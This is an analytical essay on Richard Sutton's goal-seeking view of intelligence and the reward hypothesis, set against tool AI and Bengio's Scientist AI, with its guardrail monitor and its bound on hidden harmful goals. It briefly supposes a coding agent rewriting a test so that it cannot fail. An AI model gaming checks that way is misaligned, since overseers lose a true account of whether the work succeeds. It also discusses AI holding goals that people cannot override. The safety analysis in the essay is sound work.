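# Richard Sutton's case for goal-seeking agents over tool AI

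## What Sutton means by intelligence, goals and reward

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that studies how a system can learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for that work. Sutton holds that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, so he does not consider a system intelligent if it only predicts or imitates. Some safety researchers hope instead for powerful AI without goals, because they think it would have no motive to resist the people who use it.

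Sutton defines intelligence as goal-seeking. A reader can accept this definition and still reject two other claims he makes. One is a forecast: he expects goal-seeking systems to become more capable than other systems. The other is a moral and political view: he thinks people should allow AI to have goals that people do not control.

### The four-part agent

For Sutton, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and adjusts its actions to achieve a goal. At each step it receives a reward, which is a number, and it tries to make the long-run total as large as possible. Nobody tells it which action was right, so it has to find out by trying things. This is difficult largely because an action that brings no reward now may lead to a large one fifty steps later.

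In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton described four parts that a goal-seeking agent needs. An office robot that delivers mail can illustrate them. Its perception component uses camera images and memory to work out its current situation, say "second-floor corridor, two letters left". Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation, such as turning left, knocking or waiting. Its value function estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. The estimate rises when the lift arrives and falls when a door turns out to be locked, and the robot uses these changes to adjust its policy. Its transition model predicts what each action will lead to, for instance that taking the stairs will get it to the lobby in about a minute. Sutton stresses that the agent learns this model from everything it senses, of which reward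 is a small but crucial part. The robot acts, observes what happens and corrects the model. Once the model is good enough, the robot can also plan by trying out actions in the model before it tries them in the building.

Sutton has wanted the agent to learn all this for itself since at least 2001. In *What's Wrong with Artificial Intelligence* (2001), he argued that people were still organising and correcting their systems' knowledge themselves, and that this limited any such system to what a few programmers could keep in their heads. In a note from the same month, he gave the example of a program that labels chairs in pictures, which depends on people to point out its mistakes. A robot that can try to sit down can check for itself by measuring whether the sitting worked.

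### McCarthy's definition and the thermostat

Sutton takes his definition of intelligence from John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist often credited with naming the field. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for laypeople, McCarthy (2007) defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees. The word "computational" excludes advantages such as physical strength and money, so a robot with a stronger motor may reach more of its goals without being more intelligent. McCarthy was more tentative about this definition than Sutton is. In his next answer, he said there was not yet a solid definition of intelligence independent of human intelligence, because researchers could not say in general which computational procedures count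 as intelligent.

Sutton thinks the only part that needs explaining is what it means to have a goal. He explained this in a short essay, "The Definition of Intelligence" (July 2016), and repeated the explanation in *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2020). He wrote that a system counts as achieving goals when an observer can understand it "more usefully" through the outcomes it brings about than through the mechanisms inside it. By understanding he means predicting and controlling. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who treated goals and beliefs as part of a stance that an observer takes towards a system.

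For Sutton, whether a system has a goal depends on who is observing it. A woman who doesn't know how her thermostat works can think of it as keeping the room at 20 degrees. That tells her what will happen when she opens a window in January, and what to do if she wants the room warmer, so for her the thermostat has a goal. A repairer working on the same thermostat needs to know that a metal strip bends as the air cools and closes a circuit, and that the contact has corroded. Thinking of the thermostat as keeping the room at 20 degrees is little help to him, because it is failing to do so, and Sutton concludes that for him it has no goal.

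Sutton's other example is a chess computer. A weak player does best to assume that it is trying to checkmate him. If the program does not look very deep, its programmer may predict its moves from the code and beat it that way. But not even the programmers of a very strong chess program can predict its moves by reading its code, though anyone can predict that it will win. So as systems become more capable, fewer observers should find the mechanism the better guide, and the resident and the repairer should disagree less.

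McCarthy (1979) had used thermostats in a similar way much earlier, in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, and his example makes the repairer's approach look less simple. He credited a thermostat with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He admitted that nobody needs this to understand a thermostat, but he thought such descriptions could help people repair machines as well as use them. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly "believed" the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly "believed" the water was cold. He found that neither was mistaken and that the cause was a stuck valve. A repairer may well start from what the system is for, and examine the metal strip only after narrowing down the fault.

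Sutton's notes from 2001 describe purpose as varying the means while the end stays fixed, an idea he borrowed from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rising through water gets stuck under an upturned jar, while a frog under the same jar keeps trying until it finds a way round the rim. This offers a reply to the objection that anything has a goal on Sutton's account, even a rock, whose goal would be to stay put. It also fits the later definition rather well. An observer who knows that the frog is after air can predict where it will end up but not the path it will take, whereas saying that the rock's goal is to stay put adds nothing to what she already knew about it.

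Having a goal therefore depends partly on the observer and comes in degrees. It is not just a matter of taste, because one description predicts better than the other for a given observer with a given purpose. In the essay, Sutton says that a person, a thermostat, a chess program and a corporation all achieve goals to some degree. He repeated that the ability is "not binary" in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the cognitive scientist Stephen Hanson. This view makes it hard for him to justify categorical claims, including his own that large language models have no goals.

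### The reward hypothesis

A stance is too loose a thing to program. Reinforcement learning needs a number, and here Sutton makes a second and bolder proposal, the reward hypothesis. In his wording, all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of "a single externally received number". In the usual textbook form, the agent looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

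J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …]

R₁ is the reward after the first step, R₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E stands for the average over everything that might happen while the agent follows π. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later than another counts for about 35% as much. γ can be 1 for tasks that are sure to end, such as a game. The value function estimates the same sum, starting from the agent's current situation.

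The value function lets an agent choose actions and learn from them before any reward arrives. In chess, for example, the reward might be 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, with nothing before the game ends. Suppose the agent values its present position at 0.50. It expects to reach a position worth 0.48 if it retreats a bishop and one worth 0.70 if it captures a knight, so it captures the knight. The reward may be another forty moves away, but the estimate has risen by 0.20, and the agent learns from that rise as it would from a reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, it raises its value for the earlier position by 0.02, to 0.52, and its policy becomes more likely to make such captures. This method is called temporal difference learning, and it is Sutton's best-known invention.

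Suppose the capture was a trap, and the opponent's reply lowers the estimate to 0.10. The agent then cuts its value for the position after the capture from 0.70 to 0.64. Over many games the correction spreads back to earlier positions until the capture no longer looks attractive. Taking pieces was only a sign of progress toward the goal. Sutton, a chess player, told Patel how much he admires AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, for giving up pieces in return for a better position.

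Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate argued in *The Reward Hypothesis Is False* (2022) that many goals do not fit the formula. They considered rewards that are scalar, meaning a single number, and Markovian, meaning that the number depends only on the present step. They proved that such rewards cannot express three classes of task: most tasks that balance several objectives, tasks that call for caution about risk, and what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One modal task is to explore a building while always remaining able to get back to the entrance.

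The problem arises in a simple case with several objectives. A care robot has one free hour and two patients, Ann and Bob, and its task is to maximize the expected help for whichever patient can expect less. If it always gives the hour to one patient, the other can expect nothing. If it tosses a coin, each can expect half an hour, so the coin toss is the best policy. But whatever rewards a designer assigns to the two outcomes, the coin toss earns their average, which cannot exceed the higher of the two.

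So the hypothesis is false if "all" is taken literally. Sutton says that he states the principles on the list that includes it in absolutist terms, and that softer versions without the "all" would still be interesting. Some of the counterexamples can also be answered by including more of the past in the agent's state, though the coin toss is harder to answer this way. For instance, a cautious agent can keep a running total of its gains and receive its reward at the end, based on what that total is worth to someone who dislikes risk.

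Michael Bowling, John Martin, David Abel and Will Dabney explained why in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), where they worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories. Four of their conditions are the classic axioms of expected utility theory:

- Completeness: the preferences rank any two options.
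- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that small enough odds of it cannot be outweighed.

The fifth condition concerns time. If the same step is added before two different futures, the difference in value between them must be multiplied by the discount for that step, which can't depend on the futures. Bowling and his co-authors proved that a Markovian reward can express a goal if and only if the goal meets all five conditions. The care robot's goal violates independence, because Ann and Bob are equally good choices but a mixture of them is better than either. A rule that puts any gain in safety, however small, before any amount of profit violates continuity.

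I would not call this a refutation of Sutton so much as a statement of his terms.

The hypothesis holds for goals of a certain kind, but we cannot determine mathematically whether all goals worth having are of that kind. Proving that a suitable reward exists also doesn't help anyone write it down. McCarthy's definition holds either way because it doesn't mention reward, and the robot with the coin still achieves a goal. The two papers do weaken the inference from "intelligence is the ability to achieve goals" to "intelligence is the ability to maximise reward". Sutton made that inference quickly in the conversation with Hanson, where he called a general reward-maximiser intelligent "almost by definition".

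### Whose goals?

When Patel asked what the reward of a general agent would be, Sutton answered that "the reward function is arbitrary." In chess it is winning, for a squirrel it may have to do with nuts, and for animals in general it is pleasure and the avoidance of pain. He would add a component for gaining a better understanding of one's surroundings. His theory of intelligence does not specify which of these rewards is preferable or who should choose.

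People use the phrase "its own goals" to mean quite different things. Most AI systems have assigned goals, which a designer or user gives them, such as winning a game or delivering mail. An agent may also create self-set subgoals, which are intermediate aims it adopts while pursuing its reward. An autonomous goal is an ultimate aim that people do not choose and cannot override.

Subgoals that the agent sets for itself are central to OaK (Options and Knowledge), an agent design that Sutton presented in 2025. An OaK agent builds features out of its experience. For the mail robot, one might be "the door in front of me is open". For each promising feature, the agent sets itself the subproblem of reaching a situation where the feature is present without giving up too much reward on the way. To solve the subproblem, it learns an option, which is a policy together with a rule for when to stop. It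 also learns what usually happens when it uses the option, so it can then plan with "get the door open" as a single step instead of hundreds of small movements. The agent can find this subgoal without a person specifying it, but it pursues the subgoal for the sake of a reward that it did not choose. OaK is a research plan, and Sutton says its missing pieces include networks that can learn reliably throughout their use.

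McCarthy saw a danger in this arrangement. In a passage of his 1995 paper on robot consciousness, reprinted in the blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011), he observed that in people a subgoal can become detached from the larger goal it served. For example, a child learns ideas of good and bad to please its parents and keeps those ideas for life. He wrote that robots should not let subgoals come to dominate the goals that gave rise to them.

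McCarthy plainly expected those larger goals to come from people. In the abstract of the same paper, he wrote of a robot that must "accomplish the tasks humans will give it" (McCarthy, 1995). The quotation site Quotewise attributes to him the advice that designers should think of a program as a servant and the user as a master who should be able to control it. In 1979 he also held that intelligent behaviour does not require human-like motives such as love and hate. Under the definition that Sutton adopted from him, such a servant can have any degree of intelligence. The mail robot is intelligent to the degree that its computation gets the mail delivered, regardless of who set that goal, so Sutton's case for giving AI autonomous goals has to rest on something other than this definition.

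## Why Sutton says a system that only predicts is not intelligent

A large language model (LLM) starts out as a network that learns to predict text. In this stage, known as pre-training, the network reads a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. In his interview with Patel, Sutton applied his definition of intelligence to LLMs and concluded that they are not intelligent. His argument runs as follows:

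- A system is intelligent only if it has goals that it can achieve.
- A goal has to concern changing the world.
- Predicting the next token changes nothing, because the text stays the same whatever the network predicts.
- So a system that only predicts has no goal, and is "just a behaving system".

The opening premise is McCarthy's definition, which no one has to accept. Many people would call a system intelligent because it can explain a contract or find the mistake in a proof. Sutton can use the word more narrowly, but he can't then use the definition to argue that LLMs are limited in what they can do, because whether an LLM can find the mistake doesn't depend on what we call the ability.

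The premise about changing the world is more plausible if it means that a goal must be something the system's own actions can bring closer. An astronomer who wants to predict the next eclipse has a goal, though she cannot affect the eclipse, and she can act on that goal by pointing her telescope elsewhere or looking up older records. Sutton would also reward an agent partly for understanding its surroundings better. In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), he played a video of a baby going from toy to toy and described the baby as trying to make a sound happen again, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). The baby finds out what the toys do by choosing what to do to them, whereas a network in pre-training cannot even choose which sentence to read next.

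The remaining claim, that predicting a token changes nothing, is true of pre-training, where somebody wrote the text long ago, but false of an LLM in use. When an LLM is in use, a program picks a token from the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, so each token affects what follows, and a reader may act on the result. Sutton partly acknowledged this. He told Patel that the next token is "what the actions should be", and shortly afterwards that tokens "come at you" and that you don't influence them by predicting them. Both remarks can be true, since a token is a prediction during training and an action during use. Sutton's point is then that pre-training selects actions because people wrote similar things, never because of what the actions led to. In terms of his four-part agent, an LLM trained only this way has a policy but no value function.

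In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) replied that imitation is just reinforcement learning with very short episodes. Each episode lasts one token, so the reward formula has only one term, R₁, which is higher the more probability the network gave to the correct token. R₁ could be the natural logarithm of that probability, for example, which is about −1.39 at a probability of 0.25 and −0.69 at 0.5. This formulation is fair, but it omits the terms from R₂ onwards, which represent what an action leads to later. The text also supplies the correct token, while a reinforcement learner has to find the right action by trying.

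### What prediction alone can teach

Even so, a system can learn powerful abstractions without a reward, just by reducing its prediction error, because these abstractions compress the data. Suppose a network's training text contains many of the million possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 999. The network could memorise them, but with enough of them, learning how to add and carry takes less capacity. That rule also predicts sums the network has never seen.

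Supporters of active inference hold that minds work by reducing prediction error, so they see no need for a separate reward. But their theory partly supports Sutton's case, because in it an agent also acts to make its predictions come true, which is very like having a goal.

Sutton told Patel that an LLM has no model of the world. In his view, it mimics people, who do have one, so it can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. This division seems too sharp. Written text includes tide tables and the output of computer programs, and a network that predicts those well has learned something about tides and programs. In his later reflections, Patel objected that Sutton was defining a world model by the process he thinks is needed to build one, and ignoring what the finished system can do. Sutton's case is stronger where the records leave a cause unclear. A network may learn from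 weather logs that the barometer falls before a storm, but it can't learn from the logs alone that pushing the needle down has no effect on the weather. An agent can find that out by pushing the needle, though a network can also learn it by reading about someone who did.

### Is there a right thing to say?

Sutton also argued in the interview that a system that learns during use needs some way to tell whether it did the right thing. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. According to Sutton, nothing in an LLM's set-up defines the right output, so it has no "ground truth" to learn from. He concluded that pre-training cannot even supply prior knowledge, because prior knowledge is an early guess at the truth and an LLM has no ground truth to guess at.

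Patel answered that you can ask an LLM how a user is likely to respond. Sutton agreed that it would answer, but he didn't count this as a prediction in any substantive sense, because the LLM will not be surprised if the user does something else, and will not change. Patel also mentioned models that detect a wrong approach halfway through a mathematics problem and start again, but this did not persuade Sutton. He said later that in a system that learns continually, new information goes into the weights.

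Sutton conflates judging actions with judging predictions. An action can only be right or wrong given some goal, but a forecast of rain is right if it rains, whatever anybody wants. He came close to saying this when he called building a model of the world "an even simpler case", since you predict something and then see what happens. A pure predictor could therefore have ground truth during use if it learned from what came next. A user's reply is one such outcome, so the missing part is the learning. Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, depends on this distinction between actions and predictions.

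Sutton's argument about ground truth predates LLMs. In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton (2001) argued that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. He criticized systems such as CYC, a large database of common-sense facts that people entered by hand. Such a database may contain the statement that birds have wings, but it cannot check whether they do. In a companion note, Sutton (2001) described a robot that mistakes something for a doorway and then cannot get through. If the robot has no test for getting through, a person has to correct its idea of a doorway.

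Sutton had a higher opinion of game-playing programs. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue searched through possible moves and replies, so it could check for itself that a move led to a good position. But it could not check the formula that scored those positions, which people had tuned. The backgammon program TD-Gammon went further by improving its own scoring.

Deep Blue complicates what Sutton said in 2025. He counted it as able to tell which moves were good, although it could not improve its scoring formula from experience. So a system can have a goal, and check its actions against that goal, without learning while it is in use. The fixed weights Sutton complains about in LLMs are a real limitation, but they don't show that an LLM has no goal.

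Sutton returned to the question of who keeps the knowledge correct in a 2026 podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He said that people correct an LLM's knowledge during post-training, the training that follows pre-training, and then freeze the model. But many LLMs also acquire something that looks like a goal during post-training.

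### Giving a language model a goal

Developers now train LLMs by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. When Patel interviewed Sutton, models had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel suggested that such a model has the goal of getting mathematics problems right.

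Sutton replied that mathematics is different. A system there can have the goal of finding a proof, and he allowed that LLMs are "in some way given that goal". In the physical world, he said, a system has to learn what its actions will lead to. He told Sequoia Capital that in mathematics and games we already know what each permitted step does, and that no system in the field yet learns a model of what its actions do and then plans with it. He said this with some hesitation, and rightly, because Google DeepMind's MuZero learns a model of Atari games and plans with it. Khurram Javed, his former student and business partner, narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system has discovered itself.

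With that concession, Sutton can't maintain that LLMs as a class have no goals. It doesn't matter that people supplied the goal, since they also supply the goals of a chess program and a mail robot. It is also unclear why feedback from a proof checker should count for less than feedback from bumping into a locked door.

The claim about prior knowledge also has a problem. If a pre-trained network solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, a thousand attempts will give it about ten successes to learn from. A network with random weights would almost certainly have none, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reinforce. Once a checker can determine which answers are correct, the earlier training can count as a guess at them. Patel made much the same point, adding that nobody yet knew how to train a model for olympiad mathematics from scratch. He borrowed the AI researcher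 Ilya Sutskever's comparison of pre-training data to fossil fuels, which will run out, but without which no civilisation could have got from water wheels to solar panels.

Sutton replies with an argument from history, which he made in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson": methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He told Patel that starting from human knowledge need not be bad in principle, but that in practice it "has always turned out to be bad", perhaps because researchers get locked into it. Patel's counterexample was AlphaGo, which began with human games of Go and still became better than any person, though AlphaZero later surpassed it without using human games. This dispute is about which systems will become most capable, so Sutton could be right even if LLMs have goals. Patel expects LLMs to reach human-level general intelligence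 first, and their successors to follow Sutton's design. Patel also sees a weakness in how LLMs learn from rewards, because a pass or fail mark carries only about one bit of information, even when the attempt was tens of thousands of tokens long.

Sutton doesn't think imitation is a basic part of how people learn. On the Sequoia podcast, he said that a teacher can tell a child that the capital of France is Paris, but nobody can tell the child which muscles to move to say it. Patel had brought up the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that no one could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton accepted this but called imitation "a small thing" on top of trial and error. He is probably right about how people learn to get around a room, but his view is less convincing for how they learn to prove theorems or build rockets.

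The question also arises outside mathematics, with coding agents, which are LLMs that can edit files and run programs. Suppose a programmer asks one to make a failing test pass. It edits a file, but the test fails again because a library is missing. It installs the library, runs into a conflict, writes its own replacement and keeps going until the test passes. On Sutton's account, a system has a goal for an observer who can predict it better from outcomes than from its mechanism. The programmer can foresee that the test will pass but couldn't foresee a single edit by studying the weights, so for her the agent has a goal, at least to some degree.

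Sutton could answer that a third way to predict the agent is to ask what a human programmer would do. This usually gives the same prediction. When the agent does something few programmers would do, such as rewriting the test so that it cannot fail, the outcome is the better guide. Imitation is the better guide if the agent gives up where people in its training text tend to give up. Which guide is better will vary from one agent to another, and reinforcement learning should shift the balance towards the outcome. Sutton could also point out that an agent with fixed weights does not get better at the next job by doing this one, but that repeats the complaint about learning.

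### Novel and good at the same time

In 2026 Sutton made a narrower case in *AI Creativity and Discovery*, a speech recorded for a June meeting on science and mathematics. He retold an old joke about a reviewer who finds a piece of work both novel and good, except that the good parts are not novel and the novel parts are not good. He thinks this is true of generative AI, by which he means systems that learn from examples to produce similar text, images or video. Any quality in their output comes from the examples, and any novelty comes from chance, because the program picks partly at random among likely continuations.

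Sutton says discovery takes three steps: trying many things, evaluating them, and keeping the best. Generative AI can do the first, but supervised learning, or learning from examples of the right output, gives it no way to evaluate what it produces when it runs. If somebody asks for a dozen pictures and keeps one, that person does the evaluating, and Sutton accepts the whole process as discovery.

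The joke is an exaggeration. A network that has learned to carry digits can add two numbers whose sum appears nowhere in its training text, and its answer will be new and correct without luck, though this is a modest kind of novelty. Sutton's stronger point is that a system needs some way to pick out the rare valuable result from the rest. In his version of Sutton's case, Patel included a bigger test, suggesting that an LLM trained on everything written up to 1900 would probably not come up with relativity.

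A month before the speech, an internal OpenAI model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He had asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and expected the answer to grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, The Decoder reported in May 2026 in "OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...".

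The disproof does not refute the speech, because Sutton allowed for such cases. He listed AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, among the systems that have found things that are both new and good. He added that some language models have been "augmented", and that his limit applies to them only to the extent that they rely on supervised learning. OpenAI also uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, so his claim does not cover the internal model unless that model was an exception. The disproof would count against Sutton if he had meant that nothing built on an LLM can make a discovery.

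Because of this exemption, the claim now fully covers few of the leading systems. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* noted that LLMs with search, verifiers or reinforcement learning can form part of a discovery system, but left open how far this extends beyond tasks that are easy to test. How far Sutton's objection applies to such systems depends largely on the evaluator. A proof checker or a set of software tests gives a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, so a model that learns from it is doing more than imitating. If the reward for an essay comes from a second network trained to copy people's ratings, the evaluation is itself partly imitation, and the objection still partly applies. A theory about a new material is an intermediate case, because a test exists but somebody has to run the experiment.

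Sutton ended the speech by urging people to "share the goals" with AI scientists. People would assign these goals, such as finding a proof or explaining some data, so his case for automated discovery does not support autonomous goals.

### A quarter of intelligence

Sutton said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that LLMs were an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and that this was "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". According to the podcast's summary, LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, but Sutton was estimating how much of intelligence the fluent, capable use of language makes up. He gave no measurement to support the figure. His remark is compatible with his definition of intelligence if a system can have an ability that helps in achieving goals without having a goal of its own.

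He is trying to build the rest at Oak Lab, a company he founded with Javed in 2026. They want agents that keep learning from their own experience. Simply updating a network on each new example damages what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Their remedy is to give every weight its own step size, which controls how far one example can move that weight, and to keep most step sizes tiny. They would also occasionally add new units with random weights so that the network keeps its ability to learn.

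On the podcast, Sutton said of LLMs that "the weights never change" while they talk to people. Javed, however, accepted that the coding tool Cursor already updates its autocomplete model from what users do. But he said that Cursor pools data from many people, whereas he wants a model that one person can teach. Their long-term target is a trillion-weight network that runs on 20 watts, which Javed said was impossible with current technology. The Tech reported that, in his MIT lecture, Sutton gave the lack of reliable continual learning as the main reason he had no large-scale example of OaK to show.

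## Whether tool AI and Scientist AI can do without goals

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that powerful AI need not have goals. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worried about AI pursuing the wrong goals, and thought it had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints this part of his critique. His main example of a tool was Google Maps, which he considered far more intelligent than himself at planning routes.

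In a passage that the independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), Karnofsky argued that tools and agents differ in a single step. Both calculate which action would do best by some measure, but a tool then shows the answer to a person, whereas an agent carries the action out. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If Karnofsky didn't like the route, he could change the settings, and he saw no reason why the program would try to trick him. He believed that programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all software, and he expected advanced AI to take the form of a tool by default.

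Sutton could accept most of this. On his account, Google Maps has a goal to a small degree, because a driver who knows nothing about the code can still predict that the route will be fast. Karnofsky granted that someone could fit a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes) to the program's behaviour. The important point to him was that the program does nothing to get drivers to follow its route.

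### How Scientist AI would work

Karnofsky's tool still searches for the best action. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the Université de Montréal, wants a system that explains and predicts without favouring any outcome. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) called this system Scientist AI and divided it into two parts. The world model generates theories to explain the data, and the inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

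Suppose a new drug has lowered blood pressure in nine out of ten rats. The world model might generate one theory that the drug blocks an enzyme and another that it blocks a receptor on certain cells. It weights each theory by how well it predicts the data and how short it is, halving the weight for every extra bit needed to state the theory. If the two theories are equally short and both predict nine successes in ten, they get equal weight. A theory that the drug blocks the enzyme on weekdays and the receptor at weekends may predict the data equally well, but if it takes ten more bits to state, it gets 1/1024 as much weight.

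Someone now asks whether the drug would work in a patient born without the enzyme. The probability is 10% under the enzyme theory and 90% under the receptor theory. The evidence supports the two theories equally, so the inference machine outputs the average, 50%. A network that relied only on the receptor theory would output 90%, with no sign that the other theory was equally likely. In practice there are too many theories to average over directly, so a neural network has to learn to approximate the average, partly from examples that the world model generates.

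Scientist AI also treats text differently than an LLM does. When someone writes that a drug is safe, the system records only that they wrote it. It treats the drug's safety as one possible cause of the sentence and the author's wish to sell the drug as another. The system learns to explain why people write what they do, so Bengio and his co-authors hope it will not pick up people's aims by imitating them.

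In their analysis, a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness means preferring one outcome to another. A chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier that learns only to give accurate probabilities has no such preference. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no preferences about outcomes, and its only affordance would be to report probabilities. It would also start afresh with every question, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

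Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for Scientist AI. It could help researchers make discoveries, help them find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and act as a guardrail that checks another AI's actions before they take effect. If an agent proposes to delete some old files, for instance, the guardrail estimates how likely the deletion is to break a safety rule under at least one plausible reading of the rule. It blocks the deletion if that probability is above a threshold that people have set.

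### What LawZero has shown so far

Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, as Harry Booth reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy* (2025). In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that he was now "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. LawZero published its main argument for this claim in July 2026.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, asked how likely training is to produce a predictor with a harmful goal that nobody gave it. Their central requirement is "consequence invariance". Training may score a predictor on how well it explains a fixed set of data, but never on what its answers bring about in the world. They then proved that

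P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, at any level of training error, among randomly initialised networks with about that error. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, Scientist AI is the guardrail on a mental-health chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 critical messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present the figure as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a network that fails to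 recognise one kind of manipulation will probably miss it in thousands of conversations.

The proof takes only a few lines once the reader grants that C is small, and most of the dispute will be about that assumption. According to the paper, nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The paper also specifies what converting raw text into "someone wrote this" records must achieve, but it doesn't give a finished algorithm for doing so.

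LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page included an experiment which found that existing language models could detect when researchers disturbed their internal activity, but this doesn't test the proposed design. According to The Logic, the immediate aim is a guardrail that companies could attach to the models they already have. So the published case for Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical, and it deals much more with safety than with how well such a system would perform.

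### What remains of Sutton's agent

Scientist AI keeps something like the transition model, one of the four parts of Sutton's agent. It has no reward from the world, no policy for achieving goals and no built-in value function. It also needs little perception in Sutton's sense, because the question supplies the context. This comparison is based on Sutton's general account of agents, not on any comment of his about Bengio's proposal.

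Scientist AI keeps the transition model, the part of Sutton's agent that depends least on reward. Sutton told Patel that this model is "not learned from reward" but from doing things and seeing what happens. Bengio could agree that the model isn't learned from reward, but they differ over how it is learned, because Scientist AI learns from a record of what people did and saw rather than from its own actions.

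Sutton thinks such a record will never be enough because of what he calls the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so large that nobody can teach a system everything in advance. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning what their particular clients like rather than what clients like on average. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sutton also said that a model of the environment can never be complete. A system that works from such a model will keep needing new evidence about where the model is wrong, and somebody has to gather that evidence.

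### Choosing the next experiment

Bengio answers that a system can work out which evidence would be most useful without going to get it. For each possible experiment, Scientist AI can calculate the expected information gain, or how much the result should reduce its uncertainty about the theories. People then run the experiment and add the result to the data.

In the blood-pressure example, one option is to give the drug to ten more ordinary rats. Both theories predict that it will work about 90% of the time, so the result cannot favour either and the information gain is zero. Another option is to give it to a rat bred without the enzyme. The enzyme theory predicts a 10% chance that the rat's blood pressure will fall, and the receptor theory predicts 90%. Since the theories have equal weight, the overall chance is 50%, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the result. Learning which theory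 is true would reduce that to 0.47 bits, because even the true theory gives the less likely result a 10% chance. The expected information gain is therefore 0.53 bits, and Scientist AI recommends the rat without the enzyme. If the rat's blood pressure falls, the probability of the receptor theory rises from 50% to 90%.

Scientist AI does not need the goal of making the drug work. An agent that was rewarded for each successful treatment and considered only the next rat would choose an ordinary rat, whereas Scientist AI chooses the test that the drug is more likely to fail.

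Still, the proposal includes something very like a reward. Real laboratories have too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues propose training a separate network to suggest them. The more information an experiment should yield, the more often the network would suggest it. They call this information gain a reward in this context. In Sutton's terms, the network has a policy, and an observer could predict its suggestions quite well by supposing that it aims to reduce uncertainty. Sutton would approve of that aim, since he wants agents to get some reward for understanding their surroundings.

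The network still differs from Sutton's agent in two ways. Its reward comes from a calculation inside the world model, never from what happened in the laboratory, and that reward covers a single experiment, whereas Sutton's agent adds up rewards over a long future. The short horizon makes it harder for the network to form long plans, including useful ones. Suppose nobody has yet bred rats without the enzyme, and breeding them will take six months. The breeding yields no information about the drug, so a system that scores one step at a time would never recommend it. Either someone has to present the breeding and the test as a single experiment, or the system has to look further ahead, which a value function would let it do.

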